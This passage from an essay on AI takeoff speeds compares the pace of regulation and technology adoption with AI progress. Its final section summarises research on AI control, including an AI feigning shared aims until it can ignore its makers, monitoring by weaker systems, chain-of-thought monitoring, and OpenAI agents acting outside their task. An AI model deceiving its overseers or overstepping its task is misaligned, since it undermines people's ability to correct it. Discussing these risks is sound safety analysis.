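Other counts are lower. *What Regulatory Ossification?*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, gives a median of 13 months and attributes long delays to particular agencies. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, from the consumer group Public Citizen, reports that rules with large economic effects have taken 2.4 years on average, and that those from 2016 took 3.8 years. The three counts cover different rules. Cato's median also includes a few rules that agencies issued instantly, and GAO started counting well before an agency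 had published anything.

Contested rules seem to take the longest. Cato found that the agency that runs Medicare typically needs just over a year, whereas the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) averaged a decade on the four rules it issued in the period. OSHA protects workers and can nearly always expect industry to object. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), which covers the longer period from 1981 to 2010, found that OSHA's standards took more than seven years on average and up to 19. Rules for the leading AI companies would probably resemble OSHA's more than Medicare's, because the companies have a lot to lose and many lawyers to contest the rules.

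All of these counts leave out the time Congress needs to pass a law that gives the agency its authority.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, EU lawmakers reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, three years and three months after it was proposed.

AI changed a great deal while lawmakers negotiated the EU's AI Act. ChatGPT did not exist when the European Commission wrote its proposal, which had no specific rules for general-purpose models, the kind that can do many different tasks. Lawmakers added those rules later.

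The EU AI Act applies in steps. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, bans on the worst uses applied from February 2025, and the duties of companies that make general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The Commission's AI Office could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026, more than five years after the Act was proposed. It began work alongside national authorities on that date, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

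The Act's strictest duties will take longer. They apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI that helps to choose job applicants, assess credit or run critical infrastructure, and were due to start in August 2026. Nine days before that, the EU published an amendment that moved the date to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the delay gives officials more time to produce the standards, tools and guidelines that businesses need to comply. If the dates hold, the last of these duties will start seven years and three months after the Commission proposed them.

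The amendment itself took about eight months. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 and it was in force by 27 July 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026). So the EU can legislate quickly, at least when many of the companies affected want the change.

### Washington and the United Nations

The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, has no comparable law. As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, one of them only a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

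In a speech on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

Past treaties suggest that half of this is plausible. Negotiators produced the climate convention little more than a year after their first meeting, so governments could perhaps agree on a framework that sets no limits. Independent oversight is harder. The IAEA was founded more than three and a half years after Eisenhower's speech, and the treaty that gave it most of its inspection work entered into force 13 years after that.

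### The delays in four-year doublings

These delays would matter far more in a "slow" takeoff than they did at the time. The table shows how much world output would grow during each delay if it doubled every four years, the threshold pace in Christiano's test. Over a delay of n years, output would multiply by 2^(n/4).

| Case and stage | Years | Four-year doublings | Output multiplies by |
|---|---|---|---|
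| Nuclear weapons: agree, 1945 to 1968 | 23 | 5.75 | 54 |
| Nuclear weapons: strengthen enforcement, 1970 to 1997 | 27 | 6.75 | 108 |
| Ozone: notice, 1974 to 1985 | 11 | 2.75 | 6.7 |
| Ozone: agree and enact, 1985 to 1989 | 3.8 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| Ozone: phase out CFCs, 1989 to 2010 | 21 | 5.25 | 38 |
| Climate: notice, 1979 to 1988 | 9 | 2.25 | 4.8 |
| Climate: agree, 1988 to 2015 | 27 | 6.75 | 108 |
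| US federal rule, GAO's 16 cases | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| US workplace-safety standard | 7 | 1.75 | 3.4 |
| EU AI Act: agree and enact, 2021 to 2024 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| EU AI Act: start the last high-risk duties, 2024 to 2028 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Governments took 23 years to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Over the same length of time, output would grow more than fiftyfold, compared with threefold at the pace of the postwar boom.

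The conversion makes government responses look faster relative to growth than they would be, because doublings become shorter than four years as a takeoff that passes the test continues. Even on Roodman's smooth curve, output would be doubling in under a year about a decade after the four-year doubling began. The ozone treaty, the quickest of the three big international cases, took 13 years from warning to signature.

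Output is only a rough measure of what regulators have to deal with. A country could double its output by building more of the same houses and cars without revising its laws much. But in a takeoff, the growth would come from new kinds of machines, firms and weapons, and the rules would have to change with them.

### Why law lags behind technology

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls this mismatch the pacing problem. He gave two causes in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which he edited with two colleagues. Many laws are written as if technology stood still, and the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update them are getting slower. The evidence on the second cause is mixed. Public Citizen's figures point to a slowdown, while Cato sees a problem confined to a few agencies. But the gap would grow even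 if institutions kept their present speed, as long as technology moved faster.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which all the technology of 1925 to 2025 arrives within ten years, while people think and talk no faster than they do now. That would be like living through the century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If events also sped up tenfold, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier choice.

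Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, warn that governments could rush through bad rules as well as pass good ones too late. They expect international governance to be harder, because institutions are weaker at that level and sound norms typically take "years or decades" to develop.

A common reply to Marchant is that law doesn't have to keep up with every invention, because general rules cover new cases. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) points out that the EU's rules on deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings of real people, add to criminal, privacy and platform laws that already apply to illegal deepfakes. But existing laws cover some new harms better than others. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) cites a 2024 study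 in which American social media platforms removed deepfakes reported as copyright violations but left up those reported as privacy violations. Specific laws covered only the copyright complaints.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Even fast regulators have to know what to regulate. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that they seldom know in time. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, and by the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. He gave the example of a royal commission in the early 1900s that thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

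CFCs fit the dilemma well. In the 1930s a ban would have cost little, but nobody had a reason to want one, since the gases were not poisonous and did not burn. By 1974, when Molina and Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, the gases were in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans around the world.

The dilemma doesn't explain the failure to control nuclear weapons. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb and everybody knew what it did, so the conditions for control were about as good as they could be. The Baruch Plan for international control failed because the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other. More knowledge would not have helped, and the same could be true of a race between countries to build superintelligence.

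Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended making decisions that are easy to reverse and watching closely for signs that they had gone wrong. In a continuous takeoff, people could learn some of what stronger systems would do from weaker ones, but the stronger systems would soon follow. CFCs had existed for 46 years when Molina and Rowland warned about them, and governments still had time to spend another 36 getting rid of them. In a five-year takeoff, people would have to find out what was wrong and change course in that time, while firms rebuilt their work around the technology.

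### When governments move quickly

The governments in charge did not see most of the dangers above as urgent, so the delays reflect their ordinary pace. They can move much faster in an emergency, as the United States did when it converted its industry to war production in 1942. There are several more recent examples.

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. The next day the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG, under emergency powers that Congress had given it in 1932. On 3 October, 18 days after Lehman's failure, Congress approved up to $700 billion to rescue the banks. The House of Representatives had rejected the bill four days earlier, but passed it after share prices plunged.

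The US government responded to Covid-19 just as fast, and with even more money. President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020 and two weeks later signed a relief act worth about $2.2 trillion, a tenth of the country's annual output. Vaccines also arrived in record time. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccine on 2 December. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

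Even then, some procedures kept their usual pace. The FDA's advisers met to consider the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that one reason may have been a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

The most relevant example for AI is the EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) traces the ban to worldwide outrage over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, after an update to its image-editing tools opened a loophole that let users undress people in photographs. The outrage peaked in January 2026. By March, members of the European Parliament wanted to add a ban to a pending amendment that would postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties. The ban started to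 apply on 2 December, about eleven months after the scandal. The same law postponed the high-risk duties by up to two years to allow more time to prepare.

Governments sometimes respond quickly even without a visible disaster. In July 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues to hold off on some experiments that combined DNA from different species, because they feared the results might be dangerous, though nobody had been hurt. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February to discuss safeguards. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of America's biological research, issued safety rules that laboratories had to follow if they wanted its money.

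### What the fast cases had in common

Governments sometimes move fast, perhaps because people can see the harm, they agree on the remedy, and somebody already has the power to apply it. The table shows these three factors alongside the time from the first alarm to the government's measure.

| Case | Visible harm | Agreed remedy | Powers already in place | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid relief, US | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 weeks |
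| Bank rescue, US | Yes | After a first defeat | Partly | 18 days |
| Covid vaccines | Yes | Yes | Yes | 11 months |
| Nudification ban, EU | Yes | Yes | Yes, an Act to amend | 11 months |
| DNA safety rules, US | No | Mostly | Yes, through research money | 23 months |
| Ozone, from the hole to the treaty | Yes | Mostly | Yes, the Vienna convention | 28 months |
| Nuclear weapons, to the 1968 treaty | Yes | No | No | 23 years |
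| Climate, from the IPCC to Paris | Gradual | No | No | 27 years |

Eight cases cannot prove much, especially when the person filling in the table already knows how each one ended, but they do suggest a pattern. Visible harm was not necessary for fast control, as the DNA rules show, or sufficient, as nuclear weapons show. In every fast case, people largely agreed on what to do and somebody had at least some of the power to do it.

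The remedies in the fast cases were also easier to accept politically. Governments mostly paid people or relaxed procedures, and few powerful groups object to that. The nudification ban did forbid a product, but one that earned little and had hardly any respectable defenders. The Montreal Protocol is the best example of a real sacrifice by industry, though chemical companies had substitutes to sell.

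In 2008, Congress rescued the banks in 18 days, but it took until July 2010 to pass a law meant to keep them from needing another rescue. Regulators then took until December 2013 to write the law's Volcker rule, which limits banks' bets with their own money, and banks had until July 2015 to comply. Rules for AI that is not yet dangerous are also preventive, so the slower timeline is the closer comparison.

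### Would a continuous takeoff trigger an emergency?

A continuous takeoff would probably produce visible harms, since weaker systems would cause trouble before stronger ones arrived. But governments tend to respond to a harm with rules against that particular harm. The EU responded to the Grok scandal by banning nudification apps and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. These bans do not address models that might one day escape their makers' control.

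Smooth change may also mean that no single day marks the start of an emergency. Lehman's failure and the discovery of the ozone hole were shocks that made everybody realise at once that something was wrong. If each AI model is only a little more capable than the last, every new harm may look like a slightly worse version of one that people have got used to. Climate change is the most gradual danger in the table, and it took the longest.

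The strongest reason to expect governments to respond faster to a short takeoff is that it would feel sudden even if it followed a smooth curve. If AI put millions of people out of work within a year, everyone would notice. Covid is encouraging here, because it also spread along a smooth curve and governments eventually reacted very quickly, though not early. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but most Western governments waited until mid-March to impose broad restrictions. By then, cases had been doubling every few days and hospitals in northern Italy were already overwhelmed.

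Agreement on the remedy looks further off. Nagar and Eaves observe that few governments in 2020 would have denied that Covid was an infectious disease, but governments now disagree about what AI is. The United Arab Emirates sees AI as a way to industrialise, Britain worries about large-scale harms such as cyberattacks, and others think the realistic harm is lost jobs. If the remedy for a dangerous AI is to stop building more powerful ones, it would fall hardest on the countries and companies in the lead, which was also the difficulty with the Baruch Plan.

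Even an emergency response might be slow compared with AI progress. A vaccine and the nudification ban each took eleven months. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of task that models can complete would grow about eightfold over that period.

Legal powers are the one ingredient that governments can prepare in advance. The 1985 Vienna convention restricted nothing, but it saved time when the ozone hole was reported. The Federal Reserve could lend to AIG overnight because Congress had given it the power to do so 76 years earlier. Emergency powers can also weaken with disuse. By 2012 OSHA had not issued an emergency standard since 1983, according to Construction Dive. When it ordered large employers in 2021 to have their staff vaccinated or tested for Covid, the Supreme Court blocked the order within about ten weeks.

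The EU took more than five years to get its current powers over general-purpose models. In the United States, the most ambitious of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, which would be the middle of 2028 if the president signed it on the first day of 2027.

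## How long do firms and workers take to absorb a new technology?

Firms, like governments, need time to adapt to a new technology. They have to reorganize their work around it, and people whose jobs disappear have to find others. Economists who have studied past cases usually find delays of decades. But they measured several different kinds of delay, and one of them has not held AI back.

### Electric motors in factories

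Economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. In his 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer", the economic historian Paul David argued that the history of electricity could explain it. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet in History News Network's retelling of his argument, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

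According to Devine (1983), steam engines provided about 80% of factories' capacity for driving machinery around 1900. Electricity overtook steam by 1920, and in 1929 electric motors provided about 78%, 45 years after a factory first used one.

The layout of the old factories explains much of the delay. A single steam engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, so builders stacked the machines on several floors around it. At first many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Firms could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But this often meant building a new factory, which owners had little reason to do while the old one still worked.

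For about three decades, the output of American factories grew by less than 1% a year relative to the capital and labour they used. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 2003). An earlier version of the paper attributes the surge to a new kind of factory built around electric power. This precedent supports a long delay followed by rapid change.

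Economists often describe the spread of a technology with an S-shaped curve:

share of users = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (t − m)))

Here t is the year, m is the year in which the technology reaches half of its possible users, and s is the speed of adoption. A curve that passes through 5% in 1899 and 78% in 1929 has a speed of 0.14 and reaches 50% in 1920, which agrees with Devine's date. On any such curve, going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/s years, so electric motors took about 31 years.

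### When a technology reaches a country

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) estimates how long after a technology's invention it first comes into use in a country, based on how its use there later grew. Across 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, the average lag was 45 years. Devine's figure is also 45 years, but his period ended when electric motors dominated American factories. Comin and Hobijn's ends at first use, and reaching most users takes longer still.

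Newer technologies have arrived faster. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies and 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years, though lags varied greatly.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Railway freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
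| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

On one estimate, the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in the average country shrinks by about 1.1% for each year later that the technology is invented. If that trend held, a technology invented in 2022 would reach the average country in about eight years.

Part of the apparent acceleration comes from how the researchers dated each technology and measured its adoption. They dated 4G from the first commercial network, in Norway, and counted everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they used it. They dated electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype and counted cars on the road, which gives a lag of 37 years. The estimates are also rough. Only 57% passed the tests for plausibility and precision.

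Still, AI has almost eliminated this lag. People in most countries could use ChatGPT within months of its release because they already had phones and internet connections. But firms and workers have to work out what to do differently once they have the technology, as the factory owners did.

### Workers who lose their jobs

The best evidence on how workers adjust comes from trade. Chinese imports into the United States rose rapidly in the 2000s and levelled off around 2010. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) compares commuting zones, areas within which most people live and work, by how much their industries competed with those imports. In the exposed zones, the share of people with jobs had still not recovered in 2019, nine years after imports stopped rising.

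In her response to the paper, Bertrand (2021, *Comments and Discussion*) notes that people largely did not leave for places with better prospects, although economists had expected them to. Autor and colleagues estimate that average real income fell in a substantial fraction of commuting zones, even after allowing generously for cheaper goods. The job losses also led to fewer marriages, more children in poverty, and more deaths from drugs and alcohol, especially among young men.

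In a follow-up, *Places versus People*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) tracked individual workers from 2000 to 2019. The number of jobs in exposed places more than recovered after 2010, but the share of people with jobs stayed low. The new jobs went almost entirely to young adults and to immigrants taking their first American jobs. Few former factory workers moved into other industries. Most kept working and grew old where they were, without ever fully recovering their lost earnings. The economists call this adjustment "generational". In a summary published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2025), they warn that data on places and data on people give distinctly different impressions of the recovery.

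This shock was modest by the standards of the takeoff debate. Some of the same economists estimated that it eliminated 2 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, less than 2% of American employment. In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues built for Anthropic, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030. Many of those workers have degrees and savings, which could give them an advantage over the factory workers of 2000. But unemployment would rise everywhere at once, whereas the factory workers could have moved to healthier regions.

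From 2000 to 2019 is 19 years. If world output doubled every four years, it would grow 27-fold in that time.

### How many people and firms use AI

The share of Americans who use AI seems to be either most of them or fewer than one in five, depending on the survey.

| What the researchers counted | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who report using generative AI, at home or at work | May 2026 | 62% |
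| Adults who report using it every day | May 2026 | about 15% |
| Firms that use AI in at least one business function | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 18% |
| The same, with each firm weighted by its number of employees | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 32% |
| Firms whose workers use AI in their tasks | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 23% |
| Firms that use AI in more than three functions | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | about 8% |

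The figures for adults come from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026). Those for firms come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which analyses a Census Bureau survey. The 15% and 8% follow from their findings that about a quarter of the people who use AI use it daily, and that 57% of the firms that use AI use it in three functions or fewer.

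The gap between 62% and 18% has several causes. Stanford's figure includes people who ask a chatbot for a recipe, even if their employer doesn't use AI. Most American firms are tiny, and an unweighted count treats a plumber with four employees the same as a bank. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, half or more use AI. Some employees use AI at firms that haven't adopted it, which is why the 23% is higher than the 18%. The surveys were also taken about half a year apart.

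Measured adoption also depends on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services. It then changed the question to cover any business function, and the first result was 17.3%, according to the Economic Innovation Group. The jump from the old figures to the new ones is largely due to this change.

Access to AI, use of AI and work reorganised around AI are three different things. Almost every American with a phone has access. Use depends on how often people turn to AI, and for what. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. This contrast is central to Narayanan's case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank. A firm has reorganised work when it has changed who does what because of AI, much as factory owners reorganised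 work when they rebuilt around electric motors. None of the surveys measures this directly, but most firms that use AI say it helps workers with their tasks, and only about 2% report cutting jobs.

Reorganisation can also hurt a firm's performance before improving it. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), which uses Census Bureau data on manufacturers from 2017 and 2021, finds that factories' productivity and profits fell at first when they adopted AI, with gains coming later. A manager who judges AI by its first-year results might abandon it before those gains arrive.

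By most measures, AI is still spreading fast. It reached about 53% of people within three years, sooner than the personal computer or the internet did, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). American firms expected the share of firms using AI to rise from 18% to 22% within six months. An S-shaped curve through those two points has a speed of 0.5, about three and a half times that of electric motors. On that curve, half of all firms would use AI in some function by the end of 2028, and 90% by about the middle of 2033. This is a crude extrapolation from one short forecast, and other evidence points to a slower pace. In mid-2026, executives in seven countries expected that, on net, only 4% of firms would start using AI over the next three years, though adoption among their firms was already widespread.

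Even on the faster curve, AI in "some function" could mean a chatbot that drafts marketing emails.

### AI as a normal technology

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" makes the fullest case that any transformation of the economy by AI will take a long time. By "normal" they mean that AI is in the same class as electricity and the internet, and that people should expect it to spread through society over decades, as other general-purpose technologies have.

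They divide the process into four stages, each with its own speed limits. The table follows Narayanan's slides.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Being able to do a task is easier than doing it reliably |
| Early adoption | People building simple apps with AI | People learn slowly, and safety takes time to establish |
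| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Better models speed up the first stage much more than the rest. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but answering exam questions isn't what lawyers do at work. A tool for spotting sepsis seemed accurate when its developer tested it, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and swamped doctors with false alarms. Kapoor and Narayanan looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what people will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, in order to make decisions about them. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They attribute much of this to safety, because it is harder to anticipate how a complicated model will fail.

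The later stages also hold back the earlier ones. AlphaZero surpassed every human chess player after a few hours of playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because developers had to collect data on real roads and could expand each trial only a little beyond the last. Kapoor and Narayanan think that most valuable work is more like driving than chess. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and new medical or social knowledge often requires experiments on people, which society will not let AI run at unlimited speed. According to *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts summary that the two reviewed in draft, each round of AI progress therefore has to wait until the previous one is widely used.

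They developed the argument in a guide published in September 2025 on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They point out that AI is entering a world already full of technology and regulation, and that it often speeds up parts of a job that were not the bottleneck. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, though its drawbacks are obvious. In law and science, competition may cancel out the gains. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as much, neither is better off.

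They conclude that people will have many opportunities to steer AI. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so companies, regulators and users can intervene along the way, and how fast models improve matters less. Most limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For the same reason, they told readers not to become more sympathetic to their view when a new model disappoints, or less sympathetic when one impresses.

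The history of electric motors and the 2026 surveys both fit this account, but its weakest part is the step from past technologies to AI. Unlike an electric motor, a capable AI could help to write the software, train the staff and plan the new workflow needed to use it. *Lab vs. Life* raises this objection and adds that nimble firms or lightly regulated countries could outcompete the cautious ones, as Uber did when it ignored taxi laws.

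### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, replied to Kapoor and Narayanan in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He thinks they looked at the most conservative users, but that the most aggressive ones set the pace.

His opening example is the chatbot Grok. In 2025 its owners released an update that led it to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours. They took it down briefly, then put it back, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. This is hard to reconcile with the view that worry about small errors will delay the use of AI for decades.

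Alexander, a doctor, argues that a sepsis tool spreads slowly because a hospital has to hold meetings, pay millions and train its doctors, while a chatbot needs none of that. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. He doubts that hours of use matter much, since an official could ask for a tariff policy in a single session. Many people suspected that this had happened with President Trump's 2025 tariffs, because four popular chatbots recommended the same odd formula, but the government denied it.

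He says the users who matter most in *AI 2027* are the AI companies, the government and the military. The companies are skilled at using AI, face little regulation, and already use their latest models internally. He thinks that if they build superintelligence, they can use it to get past the other obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape.

Kapoor and Narayanan thought Alexander's essay mostly talked past theirs, so they declined to answer it point by point. On hasty use, they reply that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that doesn't show how many use it, for how long, or for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. They also cite a survey in which about 12% of American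 doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These doctors are still bound by malpractice law and professional codes.

The two sides cite figures of 76% and 12% for doctors, from surveys taken at roughly the same time. The surveys asked about different things, and neither measured how often a chatbot changed a treatment. The figure for thinking models also supports Kapoor and Narayanan less than it seems to. They report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so a single product change removed a barrier that had lasted nearly a year.

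They reply that recursive self-improvement at AI companies, in which AI builds better AI, will not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems' design. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens. Their argument is more convincing for the whole economy than within an AI company, where the people who build the model also use it and can change their own procedures in a week.

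### Who gains from the delay

If firms take ten years to reorganise around a new technology, workers have more time to retrain, regulators can learn from early failures, and the kind of growth described in Christiano's test comes later. The 2026 surveys are reassuring about mass unemployment, at least for the next year or two.

Organisations that are slow to adopt AI are also slow to defend themselves against it. A hospital that has not updated its computer systems in years is exposed to criminals who adopted the newest model last week. At the pace METR measured in 2026, a defender whose models were two years out of date could use them only for tasks a hundredth as long as those the attacker's models could handle. Task length is only a rough guide to skill in attack or defence, but a two-year lag would be long in this setting, even though it is short compared with the time firms took to adopt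 electricity.

Kapoor and Narayanan see this danger and want governments to promote adoption and build resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harms that nobody predicted. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with the AI 2027 team published in Asterisk, says that spreading AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can learn to use it. This advice is sound, but the delays that slow the transformation will also slow the defences. Few of the American workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports moved into new industries, even though they had most of two decades to do so and lived in a rich country.

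The delay also doesn't affect every company. Most of the control points that Kapoor and Narayanan describe, such as product testing, liability and professional rules, apply only after a company releases a model, so a company that keeps a model for its own research doesn't face them. The joint statement acknowledges that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and possibly catastrophic, however likely or unlikely it is.

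Their guide also separates the economic argument from the safety argument. Slow diffusion supports the claim that AI's economic effects will be gradual. The claim that people can keep AI under control depends instead on monitoring, failsafes and restricted permissions working even on a system with bad aims. As they say, a reader can accept one claim and doubt the other.

### What would favour each side

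Benchmark scores will not settle the dispute, because both camps said in the joint statement of November 2025 that AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They agreed that the normal-technology view will have failed if somebody builds and deploys "strong AGI" within the decade. They define this as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top people, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

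A decade is a long time to wait for a result, so earlier signs would be more useful:

- **Hours and functions.** If models keep improving at their present speed while AI's share of working hours creeps up and most firms still use it in three functions or fewer, Kapoor and Narayanan are right about the economy. If firms rebuild whole departments around each new model within months, they are wrong.
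- **High-stakes decisions.** They predict slow adoption wherever mistakes are costly. Hospitals, courts or armies that handed such decisions to AI after only brief trials would vindicate Alexander.
- **Progress without outside users.** Kapoor and Narayanan think strong AGI needs long feedback from the real world. A company whose AI could learn unfamiliar jobs as well as a skilled person, without years of deployment first, would have shown otherwise.

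The evidence on the third sign has already shifted somewhat towards Alexander's position. Kapoor and Narayanan thought in their 2025 guide that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. METR's findings at Anthropic make that view hard to defend, though they concerned well-specified tasks, on which a model needs little outside feedback.

Evidence will arrive faster for one side than for the other. The Census Bureau and Stanford publish new adoption figures every few months, but most of what METR saw at Anthropic is still confidential.

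## What do a few years of gradual progress make easier?

A takeoff of a few years is short for legislatures and most firms, but people trying to make AI safe would much rather have a few years than a few days. In a 2018 essay, Christiano argues that gradual progress would make it obvious that AI was going to transform the world well before AI could destroy it. Researchers could try different approaches to safety, whereas in a sudden takeoff they would have to solve the problem before they had seen it. Policymakers would have time to understand AI and respond.

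### Learning from weaker systems

One worry is that an AI might pretend to share its makers' aims until it is strong enough to ignore them. In *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, Barnett describes two defences. Developers can try to make sure that no system ever lies about its intentions, or they can watch for systems that pursue the wrong aims and shut them down as they appear. If one system leaps far ahead of all others, its makers have to get its aims right the first time. If progress is continuous, each system is only slightly stronger than earlier ones, including those that monitor it. Barnett thought failures would then look less like world domination and more like a bad product launch, such as Windows Vista's.

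Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* adds that the last systems before the dangerous ones will resemble them in structure and behaviour, so safety work on the earlier systems should be especially useful. A faster takeoff leaves less time for that work.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives two examples of safety methods that grew out of general progress in AI. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. The second is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Nobody could have tested this method on models that didn't reason in words.

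Developers can also learn from the failures of weaker systems. According to Pachocki, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people during an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, but they acted outside their task and against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. The agents had apparently learned the rule without the principle behind it, and OpenAI discovered this while people could still correct it.

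### Work that companies will do anyway

Gradual progress also changes who does the safety research. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, wrote in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect…* (2022) that he had underestimated how much the speed of takeoff matters here. He argues that if takeoff is fast, the danger will never look much more obvious than it does now, so people who already worry about extinction will do most of the research. If takeoff is slow, ordinary products will misbehave first, and companies will put many people to work on the problem. People worried about extinction should then look for the parts that companies won't handle by default.

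Shlegeris had thought of some safety proposals as original inventions, such as having AI help people judge another AI's answers or having AI systems debate each other. He came to think that any company would use simple versions of them as a matter of course, and that the researchers' real contribution was to work out how far the ideas could go.

His prediction has held up quite well. Pachocki says that when OpenAI trains a model to follow its principles, the judge is usually another AI. He also distinguishes two kinds of alignment. Goal alignment means that an AI tries to do what its user asks. Value alignment means that it acts on good principles in unfamiliar situations, whether or not it believes anyone is watching. Companies may do too little about value alignment. Customers will pay for goal alignment, but they can't easily see whether a model has value alignment, so companies have less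 commercial reason to get it right.

Davidson lists further advantages of a slower takeoff. People would have more time to respond to "warning shots" (clear evidence of danger that comes before it is too late to act), and more people would be paying attention. AI would also have time to spread around the world, so there would be more competitors and less chance that one of them gained power over the rest.

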